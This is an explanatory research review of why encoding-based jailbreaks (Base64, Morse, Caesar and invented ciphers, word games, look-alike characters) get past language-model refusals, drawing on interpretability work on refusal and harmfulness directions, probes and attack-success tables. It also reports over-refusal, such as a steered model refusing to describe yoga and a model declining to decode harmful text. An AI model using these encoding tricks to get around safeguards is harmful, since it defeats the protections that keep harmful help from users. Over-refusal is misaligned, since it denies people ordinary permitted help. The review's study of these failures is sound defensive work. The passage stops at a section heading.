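# Why format-changing jailbreaks work: missing safety training or failure to read the input

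## The two explanations and what each predicts

A jailbreak is an input written to get a language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks rely on persuasion or play-acting. For example, the user invents an emergency or tells the model to answer as a character who has no rules. Others change only how the request is written. The user encodes it, respells it, translates it into a language with little text online, or draws it as a picture, and a model that refused the plain English version often doesn't refuse the new one. Researchers have known about these format changes since at least 2023 and still disagree about why they work.

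Both explanations depend on how developers build and train a model. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters, and gives each one a number. The model converts those numbers into long vectors called activations, transforms them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It writes a reply by repeating this process one token at a time. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In doing so, it learns languages, spelling habits, programming and many codes that nobody set out to teach it. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety training is the part of this later stage in which developers present harmful requests and adjust the model until it refuses to help.

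Many companies also run a filter, a separate system that checks the model's inputs or outputs and can block either. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) justify such monitoring at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* by arguing that current training alone does not make refusal robust enough.

One explanation of format-changing jailbreaks is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a disguised request and answer it because its safety training never covered that kind of input. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalization. The other explanation is that the model does not properly read the disguised request, so it does not recognize it as one it was trained to refuse.

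*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) separates the two explanations by the repair each implies. If safety behaviour is tied to the written form of the input, developers should do more safety training on the new form. If the model cannot read the new form, that training won't fix the problem, and the model needs to get better at reading it. Which explanation is right also affects what a published jailbreak rate means, because a benchmark that checks only for refusals will count a confused reply as a successful attack.

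### Reading, recognising and acting

To refuse a request because of its content, a model has to read the request (work out what it asks for), recognise the harm (represent internally that the request is harmful), and act on that recognition by refusing. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same result, a missing refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make this point about the last two steps in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They note that when a model answers a harmful request, an observer who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and did not act on it.

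A model may recover the meaning of an encoded request when explicitly asked to decode it (reading on demand) but not while answering normally (reading in use). "The model cannot perceive it" could describe a failure of either ability, and the two failures need different repairs. If a model cannot read a cipher even on demand, it has to learn the cipher; otherwise it only has to apply the ability it already has when answering, perhaps through an instruction to decode first.

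Researchers can't measure whether a model reads a request by counting refusals. A refusal is some evidence that the model read the request, but if a study treats refusals as proof of reading and then asks whether models refuse what they read, its definition partly determines the result. Bin Safi instead uses a multiple-choice test of whether the model can identify a request's meaning when asked. The model sees a rewritten request and four candidate meanings, and the experimenter takes the answer from the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. The model can't refuse because it writes no reply. Each item appears four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, because small models tend to favour one letter whatever the question. Bin Safi acknowledges that picking the right meaning does not prove that the same internal representation is available when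 the model writes a free reply.

Testing whether a model reads a reformatted request when responding to it needs a different measure. One candidate is engagement, the share of responses that answer or refuse the actual request rather than going off topic or producing unusable text. On harmful requests, engagement can overstate reading, because it counts refusals and a model might refuse a string merely for looking odd. Engagement on harmless requests in the same format is a cleaner measure, since a model has little reason to refuse a request for a bread recipe.

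Under mismatched generalization, the model reads the request correctly but fails to recognise it as harmful or to act on that recognition. Under the reading explanation, the model fails earlier, when it reads the request. Both explanations can be true. A model may misread half of a set of encoded requests and understand and answer the other half. Both failures can also have the same cause, since a format that is rare in pretraining is likely to be missing from safety training too. One failure can also follow the other. If a developer improves a model's reading of some script, harmful answers can replace off-topic replies because nobody trained the model to refuse in that script.

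### Why a failure to act does not prove that data were missing

If a researcher shows that a model read a request, classified it as harmful and answered anyway, the result has at least four possible causes. One is that the safety data lacked examples in that format.

One possible cause is calibration. Aziz and colleagues found that when requests were translated, the internal harm signal was present but shifted downward, so harmful requests less often reached the range in which the model refuses. More data or a different threshold might correct this. Another cause is what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, where the prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Format-changing attacks often include such instructions with the encoded text, such as a demand to reply in the same code, and these may partly explain why the attacks succeed.

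Which jailbreaks work on a model depends partly on chance in pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested small models pretrained on 25 different data mixtures, with three random seeds per mixture. The researchers gave two copies of each pretrained model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which made 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Two models from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 in how often they failed to refuse each prompt. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models with the same pretraining data but different pretraining seeds, and was only slightly lower, at 0.779, when the pretraining data also differed.

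So a model can fail on a prompt that another model, trained on identical data, refuses. The models had a billion parameters or fewer and the prompts were jailbreaks in general, so the result may not fully apply to large models and encoded text. Data still matters, since the pretraining mixture accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, though with a wide margin of error. But one model's failure on one format is weak evidence about what its training set contained. To show that data were missing, researchers have to add the data and check that the model then refuses.

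### Directions inside the model

To find out which step broke, researchers look at activations. At any layer and token position the model's state is a vector of some thousands of numbers; call it h. A researcher runs a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones through the model, records h at the same place each time, and averages each batch. The difference-of-means direction is then

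v = (mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation) / ‖mean harmful activation − mean harmless activation‖

The double bars stand for the length, or norm, of the vector, so v has length 1 and points from the harmless average towards the harmful one. Three operations use it:

- Score a request: h·v, the sum of the products of matching entries.
- Remove the direction: h′ = h − (h·v)v, which leaves a score of zero.
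- Add the direction: h′ = h + λv, where λ sets the strength.

In an invented two-dimensional example, the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless average 1.4. A new request with activation (3, 1) scores 2.6, which is nearer the harmless average. Removing v changes the activation to (1.44, −1.08), which scores 0. Adding v with λ = 4 to the original activation raises the score to 6.6, close to the harmful average.

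Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) identified the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless training requests to compute candidate vectors for each of 13 open chat models, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate at every layer for each template token that follows the user's text, then kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate requests. When they removed that direction at every layer and position, the models largely stopped refusing a set of 100 harmful requests and wrote unsafe text. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

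These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, which a correlation alone would not show, but they do not establish what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that their "refusal direction" might equally represent harm or danger. That ambiguity matters here because it leaves unclear whether the direction reflects recognising harm or acting on that recognition.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. The informative cases were the model's mistakes, where it had accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. They found that accepted harmful requests sat closer to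 other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to other accepted requests at the end of the prompt. The earlier position seems to encode whether the model classifies the request as harmful, and the later one whether it will refuse. They also found that the directions taken from the two positions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

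Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore designed a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. After a request about baking a cake, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

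A reader of the LessWrong forum post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The authors agreed that the refusal direction may do something shallow, mostly prompting words that express refusal. The objection limits what we can conclude from a high refusal score. It does not affect the harmfulness result or the finding that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harm signal stays high, which is a failure to act on the harm signal.

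The gap between the two directions also depends on where in the model one looks. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a Microsoft paper of July 2026, measured it layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most alike around layer 12 and drew apart in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. At layer 27 the researchers scored three kinds of successful jailbreak on both directions:

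- Role-play prompts scored high on harm and low on refusal.
- Requests that a second model had reworded scored low on harm and, oddly, high on refusal.
- Requests hidden inside a code-completion task scored low on both, and looked much like harmless prompts.

The reworded requests scored high on the refusal score and the model complied anyway, which suggests that the score doesn't capture the whole mechanism. Of the three kinds of request, those hidden in code are the closest to a format change. The model read them well enough to give harmful answers, but it showed almost no harm signal before it began to reply. It seems to have mostly understood the requests without recognizing that they were harmful, although a direction computed from plain English requests may not detect harm in code.

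Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that its recognition and refusal signals would rise together. The success rate of attacks that reworded the request fell from 47% to 6%, while the rate for requests hidden in code fell only from 35% to 29%. Strengthening the link between recognition and refusal helps little when the model barely recognizes the harm. The contrast was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, where the same training cut the success rate of the code attack from 69% to 24%.

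Using a single vector for each concept is a simplification. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found distinct directions, with refusals on safety grounds grouping separately from refusals for a stated lack of ability. So if one direction has no effect on an encoded request, a different direction may be controlling refusal.

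### Probes

The score h·v with a cut-off is a simple example of a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test what information they contain. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. Kramár and colleagues describe a practical version in which the system steps in when the probe's output passes a threshold, before the model continues its reply. Google has put such probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

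Probes can be misleading evidence of whether a model recognizes harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that separated harmful from harmless requests with over 98% accuracy on familiar data. On unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to nearly zero. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these requests because they had learned phrasing and trigger words.

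A probe that fires on an encoded harmful request may be responding to the encoding rather than the harm. Researchers can check this by encoding harmless requests the same way and seeing whether the probe still separates them from the harmful ones. A probe that does not fire may have failed to carry over to the new format, even though the harm signal is present.

### An invented example with harmless controls

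The same precaution applies to refusals. Two imaginary models, A and B, each refuse 95 of 100 harmful requests and 5 of 100 harmless ones in plain English. When a tester encodes the harmful requests, each model fails to refuse 75 of them. A benchmark that counts every non-refusal as a successful attack gives both models an attack success rate of 75%.

Model A's replies are mostly off topic, while Model B's mostly supply what the user asked for. Wei and colleagues kept a separate class for unclear outcomes for this reason, and Bin Safi sorts responses into answers, refusals, off-topic text and unusable text. The tester then encodes 100 harmless requests on matched topics. All the numbers here are made up.

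| Encoded requests, out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: refused | 25 | 25 |
| Harmful: off-topic reply | 70 | 5 |
| Harmful: harmful answer | 5 | 70 |
| Harmless: refused | 24 | 3 |
| Harmless: off-topic reply | 70 | 5 |
| Harmless: useful answer | 6 | 92 |

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines the harm gap as the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on matched harmless ones. When the requests are in plain English, both models have a gap of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. When the requests are encoded, Model A's gap is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01 and Model B's is 0.25 − 0.03 = 0.22.

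Model A's refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. It seems to refuse about a quarter of all requests in this format, and its useless replies to harmless ones suggest that it doesn't decode the input when answering. Only a decoding test would show whether it can do so when asked. Model B reads the format well and still refuses harmful requests somewhat more often than harmless ones, so its problem is in recognising harm or acting on it, and a probe could help decide which. More safety training in the format is worth trying on Model B. On Model A, it might teach the model to refuse anything that looks encoded, which would raise the refusal rate but leave almost no difference between harmful and harmless requests.

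A harm gap near zero can mean that a model cannot decode a format and refuses everything written in it, rather than that the model no longer recognizes harm. Zhang and colleagues count such cases as decoding failures and do not report a harm gap for them.

### Eight tests

Some tests separate the two explanations poorly. For example, both predict that refusals should return when the model is asked to decode the request and then answer its own decoding. If the model reads encoded text only on demand, the instruction makes it read the request. If safety training missed the format, decoding puts the request into plain language, which the training did cover. The replies the model gave before it was asked to decode help to tell the explanations apart. Off-topic text suggests it failed to read the request, while harmful answers suggest safety training missed the format.

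Training a model to refuse harmful requests in a cipher can't show which explanation is right, because the safety examples also give the model practice at reading the cipher. A better experiment would train a second copy of the model only on harmless tasks in the cipher. If that copy starts refusing harmful requests written in the cipher, poor reading was the obstacle.

The two explanations differ most in what they predict for more capable models. A model that reads the input better should give more harmful answers if safety training is what's missing, but should refuse more often if poor reading is the whole problem. In line with the first explanation, Wei and colleagues warned that larger models could widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers, unless that training broadened too. The results of Chua and colleagues' code attack also fit the first prediction.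 Before any extra training, the attack succeeded 35% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 69% of the time on the 70-billion-parameter one.

The table considers each explanation on its own. The predictions in the first column assume that the model can read the request, and those in the second assume that its safety behaviour works once it has read the request.

| Test | Safety training never covered the format | The model does not properly read the format |
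|---|---|---|
| Reading test: ask the model to decode or identify the request | High score | Low score if it cannot read the format at all; high if it reads only on demand |
| Breakdown of responses to harmful requests | Mostly harmful answers | Mostly off-topic or unusable text |
| Harmless control in the same format | Useful answers; harm gap shrinks because refusals of harmful requests fall | Off-topic replies here too; harm gap near zero |
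| Probe during a normal reply | Content of the request is present; harm signal present if acting failed, weak if recognition failed | Little trace of the content; harmful and harmless requests look alike |
| Adding the harmfulness direction | Where a harm signal survives, harmful requests reach refusal before harmless ones do | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together |
| Decoding first | Refusals replace harmful answers | Refusals replace off-topic text if the model reads on demand; little change if it cannot |
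| Training on the format | Safety examples restore refusal of harmful requests only | Safety examples raise refusal of everything in the format unless they also improve reading; practice on harmless tasks restores the harm gap |
| A more capable model with the same safety training | More harmful answers | Fewer off-topic replies and more refusals of harmful requests |

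## Base64 and other ciphers that models can decode

The missing-training explanation began with Base64, a standard way of writing computer data in ordinary characters. It turns every three bytes into four characters from a fixed set of 64, so "cat" becomes "Y2F0". Email programs use it for attachments, it is common on the web, and anyone can decode it. In 2023 Wei and colleagues found that the best models of the time could follow instructions written in Base64.

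### Base64 in 2023

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo on 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's safety tests. Different versions of the attack encoded the request, asked for an encoded reply, or did both. The replies were sorted by hand into harmful answers, refusals and unclear replies. Each cell below gives the percentages for those three categories in that order. A single request changes a percentage by about three points.

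| Version | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no attack | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 3 / 97 / 0 |
| Encoded request, encoded reply demanded | 34 / 66 / 0 | 38 / 56 / 6 | 3 / 6 / 91 |
| Encoded request, no demand about the reply | 9 / 88 / 3 | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 53 / 47 |
| Encoded request with no other text | 16 / 81 / 3 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Plain request, encoded reply demanded | 6 / 94 / 0 | 3 / 94 / 3 | 0 / 9 / 91 |

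Encoding a request in Base64 did little by itself. When the prompt gave no instructions about the reply, GPT-4 still refused 88% of encoded requests and Claude refused 97%. In one published example, GPT-4 decoded a request about laundering money through an online shop, wrote it out, and then declined to help. What these models had learned about refusing carried over to Base64 most of the time.

Most of the failures came when the model also had to reply in Base64. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that the text a model has already decoded or written affects whether it refuses. A model that replies only in Base64 doesn't put the request into plain English first, and its safety training probably included few refusals in Base64. Competing objectives may also explain part of the effect. When the researchers also told the model how to begin its reply and which words to avoid, the share of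 harmful answers rose to 56% for GPT-4 and 66% for Claude. Those figures reflect the combined effect of the encoding and the added instructions.

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave almost no harmful answers, but it wasn't safer. Most of its replies to the main attack were unclear, and in a published example it said it could not understand a Base64 request. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was therefore more careful in plain English but gave more harmful answers in Base64, as one would expect if its ability to read Base64 had grown faster than the coverage of its safety training.

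The same experiment included ROT13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The models mostly could not read it. GPT-4's replies to ROT13 requests were unclear 62% of the time and Claude's 91%. In reply to a request for websites selling unlicensed guns, one model listed websites offering fonts, having decoded most of the sentence but not the word that made it harmful.

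### One harmless question

As a control, Wei and colleagues sent each model only one harmless question, whose answer is "unicorn", under each attack. GPT-4 answered correctly in all four Base64 versions, Claude in three, and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. Claude failed in the main version, where both the request and the reply are encoded.

Claude's failure on the control question is hard to interpret, because under the same attack it gave harmful answers on the right topic to 12 of the 32 requests. It may have read the question and garbled the encoded reply, or it may have been able to read only some of the requests. One question can't settle this, but 32 harmless requests matched to the harmful ones would have come much closer. The control is more informative for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which failed it but refused 53% of the harmful requests in the version of the attack that made no demand about the reply.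 Some of those refusals may have been reactions to a strange string of characters.

The researchers measured the models' replies but could not see their training data, so they could only infer that safety training contained nothing like Base64. They called this likely and described their evidence as "indirect confirmation". Their figures rule out the simplest version of the claim, that safety training had no effect on Base64 requests, because GPT-4 refused 88% of them. Either the training included some encoded text or the habit of refusing partly generalised to it. The evidence better fits a weaker claim, that safety behaviour extended partly to Base64 but not as far as the models' ability to read and write it.

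### Ciphers that only the stronger model can read

A second experiment, reported in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), tested more codes and measured how well the models handled each. Its framework, CipherChat, explains a cipher to the model, shows it three harmful exchanges written in that cipher, and then sends an encoded request. Human annotators read 50 replies per cipher and counted a reply as valid if it was natural and relevant to the request. GPT-4, acting as judge, then estimated the share of unsafe replies to 199 requests about crime. The table gives both figures as percentages, with a dash where the model produced too few valid replies for the researchers to report a rate.

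| Format | GPT-3.5 Turbo: valid | GPT-3.5 Turbo: unsafe | GPT-4: valid | GPT-4: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English with three harmful examples | 100 | 3.5 | 100 | 1.0 |
| English as ASCII character codes | 48 | 37.2 | 100 | 68.3 |
| English in Morse code | 0 | – | 86 | 55.3 |
| English in a Caesar cipher (shifted alphabet) | 0 | – | 94 | 73.4 |
| English in Atbash (reversed alphabet) | 0 | – | 24 | – |
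| Chinese as UTF codes | 52 | 39.2 | 98 | 46.2 |
| Chinese as Unicode numbers | 72 | 26.6 | 98 | 10.7 |
| Plain English, described to the model as a cipher | 100 | 38.2 | 96 | 70.9 |

A cipher worked as an attack only on a model that could decode it. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced no valid replies in Morse code or the Caesar cipher, while most of GPT-4's replies were valid and a majority were unsafe. Ciphers that the researchers invented, which could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data, did not work at all.

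GPT-4 read Morse code and the Caesar cipher far better than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, and it gave far more harmful answers. This counts against the view that these jailbreaks work only because models fail to read the input, since the better reader should then refuse more often. A model can't give a relevant, harmful answer to a request it hasn't read, so in those cases the failure came after reading.

Counts of replies can't rule out a narrower version of the reading explanation, in which a model works out a request's meaning only piece by piece as it writes the answer, after the point where it would normally have started to refuse. This would fit the Base64 result, where GPT-4 usually refused if it was free to write in plain English.

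The last row of the table weakens CipherChat as evidence about safety training. In that version, the request, examples and replies were all in plain English, but the prompt told the model that it was communicating in a cipher. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies 70.9% of the time, about as often as with the real ciphers. With the same kind of harmful examples but no mention of ciphers, the rate was 1%. The framing can therefore defeat GPT-4's refusals without any change of format, and these figures don't show how much the encoding added. Even with nothing to decode, GPT-4's rate was nearly double GPT-3.5 Turbo's, so part of the stronger model's vulnerability seems to come from following instructions more faithfully.

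The Chinese results for Unicode numbers are an exception to the pattern, because GPT-4 gave more valid replies than GPT-3.5 Turbo but fewer unsafe ones. A model that reads a format better can more easily give harmful answers, but its safety training is also more likely to work. Which effect is stronger varies with the format.

*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) later found that models could learn made-up letter codes from the prompt, and that more capable models were vulnerable to more complicated codes.

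In *Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking*, Peng, Long and colleagues (2024) also used formats that people can learn quickly. They rewrote 300 harmful questions using four existing word games, such as the children's game Ubbi Dubbi, which adds a syllable throughout each word, and eight rules of their own. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, classified the replies as harmful, unclear or refused. The researchers conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. The results for the existing word games support this, with GPT-4o giving harmful answers to 85–93% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini to 60–75%.

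The results for the invented rules are more mixed. One rule inserted a marker before every other letter. GPT-4o-mini's replies were 70% unclear, 29% harmful and 1% refusals, while GPT-4o's were 21% unclear, 47% harmful and 32% refusals. GPT-4o could read the text more often, and it gave both more harmful answers and more refusals. Four other rules moved or swapped letters, and GPT-4o-mini could already read most of that text, with at most 16% of its replies unclear. On all four, GPT-4o refused more often than GPT-4o-mini and gave fewer harmful answers. In this data, greater capability made a model less safe mainly where the weaker model had trouble reading the input.

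### Replies that are neither refusals nor any use

How far these attack rates can be trusted depends on what counts as success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, began with a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic defeated GPT-4's safety training 43% of the time. When they repeated the attack and read the full replies, they found them mostly vague or incoherent. They then built a scoring method that measures how much a reply would help someone who wanted the forbidden information:

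score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5, and the method converts those ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a hypothetical reply rated 2 for specific and 4 for convincing gets 0.25 and 0.75, which average to a score of 0.5. A nonsense reply that doesn't refuse gets the lowest rating on both and scores 0, the same as a refusal.

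To check the method, five people rated 1,361 replies from four models under 17 jailbreaks. Some earlier studies had searched replies for stock refusal phrases and counted replies without them as successes. On a scale from 0 to 1, that approach scored replies 0.48 higher on average than the human raters did, while the new method was off by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it rated as strongest tended to be among those people found least useful. The new method's correlation was 0.85.

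Souly and colleagues traced part of the discrepancy to a drop in the models' ability to respond when prompts were rewritten with jailbreak methods, which they found in two experiments. For ciphers, this means a model can decode a request well enough to stay on topic but still answer it worse than it would in plain English, perhaps because the decoding is imperfect or takes effort away from the answer.

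Wei and colleagues did not grade harmful answers for accuracy and reported only an impression that many were informative. Peng and colleagues write that replies to their invented codes are typically "filled with hallucinations". Such a reply can still show that the model read the request and did not refuse, which is enough to tell whether the cause was missing safety training or a failure to read the input. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the attack is.

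### A model whose safety data are known

For the experiments on commercial models, nobody outside the companies knows what the safety training contained. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* by training a small model on an artificial language, which let them choose what every stage of training included.

Each input in this language combines task tokens, which stand for operations, with a string of text tokens that the operations act on. The researchers compare these tokens to the words in a request such as "design a bike". Designing a bike is harmless and designing a bomb is harmful, but asking for the history of bombs is harmless, so whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of words. They likewise declared certain combinations of tokens unsafe in the artificial language. The model first learned the language and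 its operations, then learned to follow instructions. In safety training, it learned to refuse unsafe combinations by outputting a single "null" token.

To imitate a format change, the researchers gave some operations two names, the task tokens f and f′, so that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. Safety training included f but not f′. An unsafe request written with f′ therefore means the same as one the model had learned to refuse, much as a Base64 request means the same as its English original.

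The researchers examined three common methods of safety training and found a similar mechanism in each. A layer of the model multiplies an activation x by a weight matrix W. The null space of W is the set of activations for which Wx = 0, so the layer passes nothing on. Safety training changed the weights slightly, moving activations from unsafe requests closer to this null space while those from safe requests passed through as before. Safe and unsafe requests came to form separate clusters inside the model. Jailbreak inputs produced activations similar to those of safe requests, so they did not trigger the change from safety training, and the model processed them as if they were safe.

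In the terms used for larger models, this is a failure to recognise harm. The model could carry out the operation, but its internal state did not mark the request as unsafe. The experiment shows that leaving a form out of safety training can cause this failure even when the model has fully learned the form, which observing GPT-4 could not establish.

The artificial-language experiment doesn't show that the same thing happened in GPT-4. Each hidden form in the language is a single token that the model has already learned, whereas a Base64 request is a long string that a model may decode well, badly or in part. Using known tokens rules out misreading as a cause of failure, but it means the experiment can't measure how often models misread requests in practice. The unsafe combinations are also arbitrary. A model trained on human writing has processed many descriptions of what bombs do before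 its safety training begins, which may help it extend refusal to a new format. The small model had no comparable knowledge, so the experiment probably exaggerates how narrowly safety training generalises. However, Jain and colleagues found the same separation of safe and unsafe requests in two Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using ordinary English instructions.

### Training on one code and testing on another

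Peng and colleagues ran a more direct test on a large model, Llama-3.1-70B, by supplying the missing training. They made eight copies of the model and trained each to refuse harmful requests written under one of their eight invented rules, mixing in 2.7 times as much general-knowledge data. They then tested every copy on all eight rules.

Each copy learned to resist attacks that used its own rule, which succeeded only 0% to 3% of the time. Attacks using the other seven rules succeeded 23% to 75% of the time, and the rule a copy had trained on made hardly any difference to these rates. For example, the success rate for one letter-reversing rule stayed between 23% and 29% in all seven copies trained on other rules. The researchers don't give rates for the model before this training, so it may have slightly improved resistance in general, but nothing suggests that training on one rule protected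 against any other rule in particular.

A second test used ciphers that were much more similar. One inserted a fixed string between the letters of each word. After training on it, the model gave harmful answers only 2% of the time. When the researchers changed only the string, that rate rose to between 75% and 98%, depending on the string.

The model seems to have learned to refuse one specific pattern. If it had learned to decode this kind of text and judge its content, a different separator should hardly have mattered. This supports the view that refusal is tied to the written form of a request. It also suggests that a developer who adds one encoding at a time to the safety data will always lag behind users, who can easily invent new ones.

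The test does not show what the model learned about the rule it did resist. In the safety examples, text written under that rule always came with a refusal, and the researchers tested the trained copies only on harmful requests. A model that refused everything in that format would have scored the same 2%. A comparison with harmless requests is most clearly needed for look-alike characters, where researchers have measured harm gaps under encoding.

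### Asking models to decode

Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, came closer to such a comparison. They asked five models to decrypt text, without asking them to follow any instructions in it. For each of nine ciphers, they compared results on 78 harmless passages, 100 harmful instructions and the opening lines of 100 harmful replies. The prompt included a worked example and told the model to reason step by step, so the test measures how well models decode text when asked to.

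Only three of the nine ciphers were readable enough to be useful, and mainly for two of the models. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model decrypted exactly.

| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: harmless | Claude: harmful instructions | Claude: harmful replies | GPT-4o: harmless | GPT-4o: harmful instructions | GPT-4o: harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar | 99 | 64 | 78 | 90 | 76 | 95 |
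| Atbash | 90 | 58 | 56 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
| Morse | 95 | 61 | 71 | 86 | 86 | 89 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted nearly every harmless text in a Caesar cipher but only 64% of the harmful instructions. Since the cipher was the same, Claude probably read the harmful text, recognised the harm and often declined to write it out. A second measure, BLEU, gives partial credit for overlapping words, which helps to separate refusals from mistakes. For Caesar, BLEU fell from 1.00 on harmless texts to 0.65 on harmful ones. The share of perfect answers fell by almost the same amount, which suggests that Claude withheld about a third of the instructions entirely. For Atbash, BLEU fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, so Claude usually produced most of the text with a few words wrong. Maskey and colleagues noticed models writing "boom" where the text had "bomb".

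GPT-4o, by contrast, decrypted harmful instructions in Morse exactly as often as harmless text, and the openings of harmful replies slightly more often. The harmless passages were not matched to the harmful ones in length or subject, so small differences mean little, but Claude's 35-point gap in the Caesar cipher is too large to dismiss for that reason.

These results complicate the claim that safety training misses encoded text. Claude's safety training carried over to a Caesar cipher often enough to interfere with decoding, an arguably harmless task, since decoding a dangerous question doesn't answer it. Maskey and colleagues count this as excessive refusal and would prefer a model to decode the instruction, notice that it is harmful and then respond with care. They treat avoiding excessive refusal and suppressing harmful replies as separate goals, and most of the models they tested were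 better at one than the other.

They also tested GPT-4o with Llama Guard, a filter made by Meta. When Llama Guard checked the encrypted input, GPT-4o decrypted 73% of the harmful instructions written in a Caesar cipher, compared with 76% without a filter. When Llama Guard checked the decrypted output, it could detect the harm because the text was in plain English, and the figure fell to 7%. GPT-4o still decrypted 91% of the harmless texts.

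Models varied so much in their ability to decrypt that the same cipher tested different things in each. Gemini 1.5 Pro decrypted 4% of the harmless Caesar texts exactly and Mistral Large 8%, so if either didn't refuse a request, it could easily have been because it couldn't read it. That explanation is hard to defend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which decrypted 99%. Refusals also varied by developer. When Peng and colleagues wrote requests in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 77% of them and GPT-4o refused none.

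The newest model in these tests is a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so the measured refusal rates are not reliable estimates for the models of late 2026. Current models are far more capable, so they can very probably read Base64, Morse and simple letter ciphers. Many also reason in writing before they answer, which lets them decode the request first. If a current model fails to refuse a harmful request in one of these common codes, it is unlikely to be because the model couldn't read it. Whether a particular model refuses depends on its safety training, and finding out requires a new test of that model with both harmful and harmless requests.

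## Look-alike characters and the missing test with harmless requests

The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look the same on a screen, but computers store them as different characters. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs. A person can easily read an English sentence in which Cyrillic homoglyphs replace some of the Latin letters, but a tokenizer splits it differently from the original. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the swap roughly quadrupled the number of tokens.

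Systems that depend on familiar tokens can fail on look-alike text. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced 20% of the characters in AI-written texts, and a detector that had caught all of the originals caught only 59% of the altered versions. Chat models do better. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that the most popular ones usually recognise a look-alike and restore the original character, though they miss some, including one look-alike of the digit 7. Look-alike text is a good format for comparing the two explanations because models can mostly read it even though its tokens are unusual.

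### Four models and 200 matched requests

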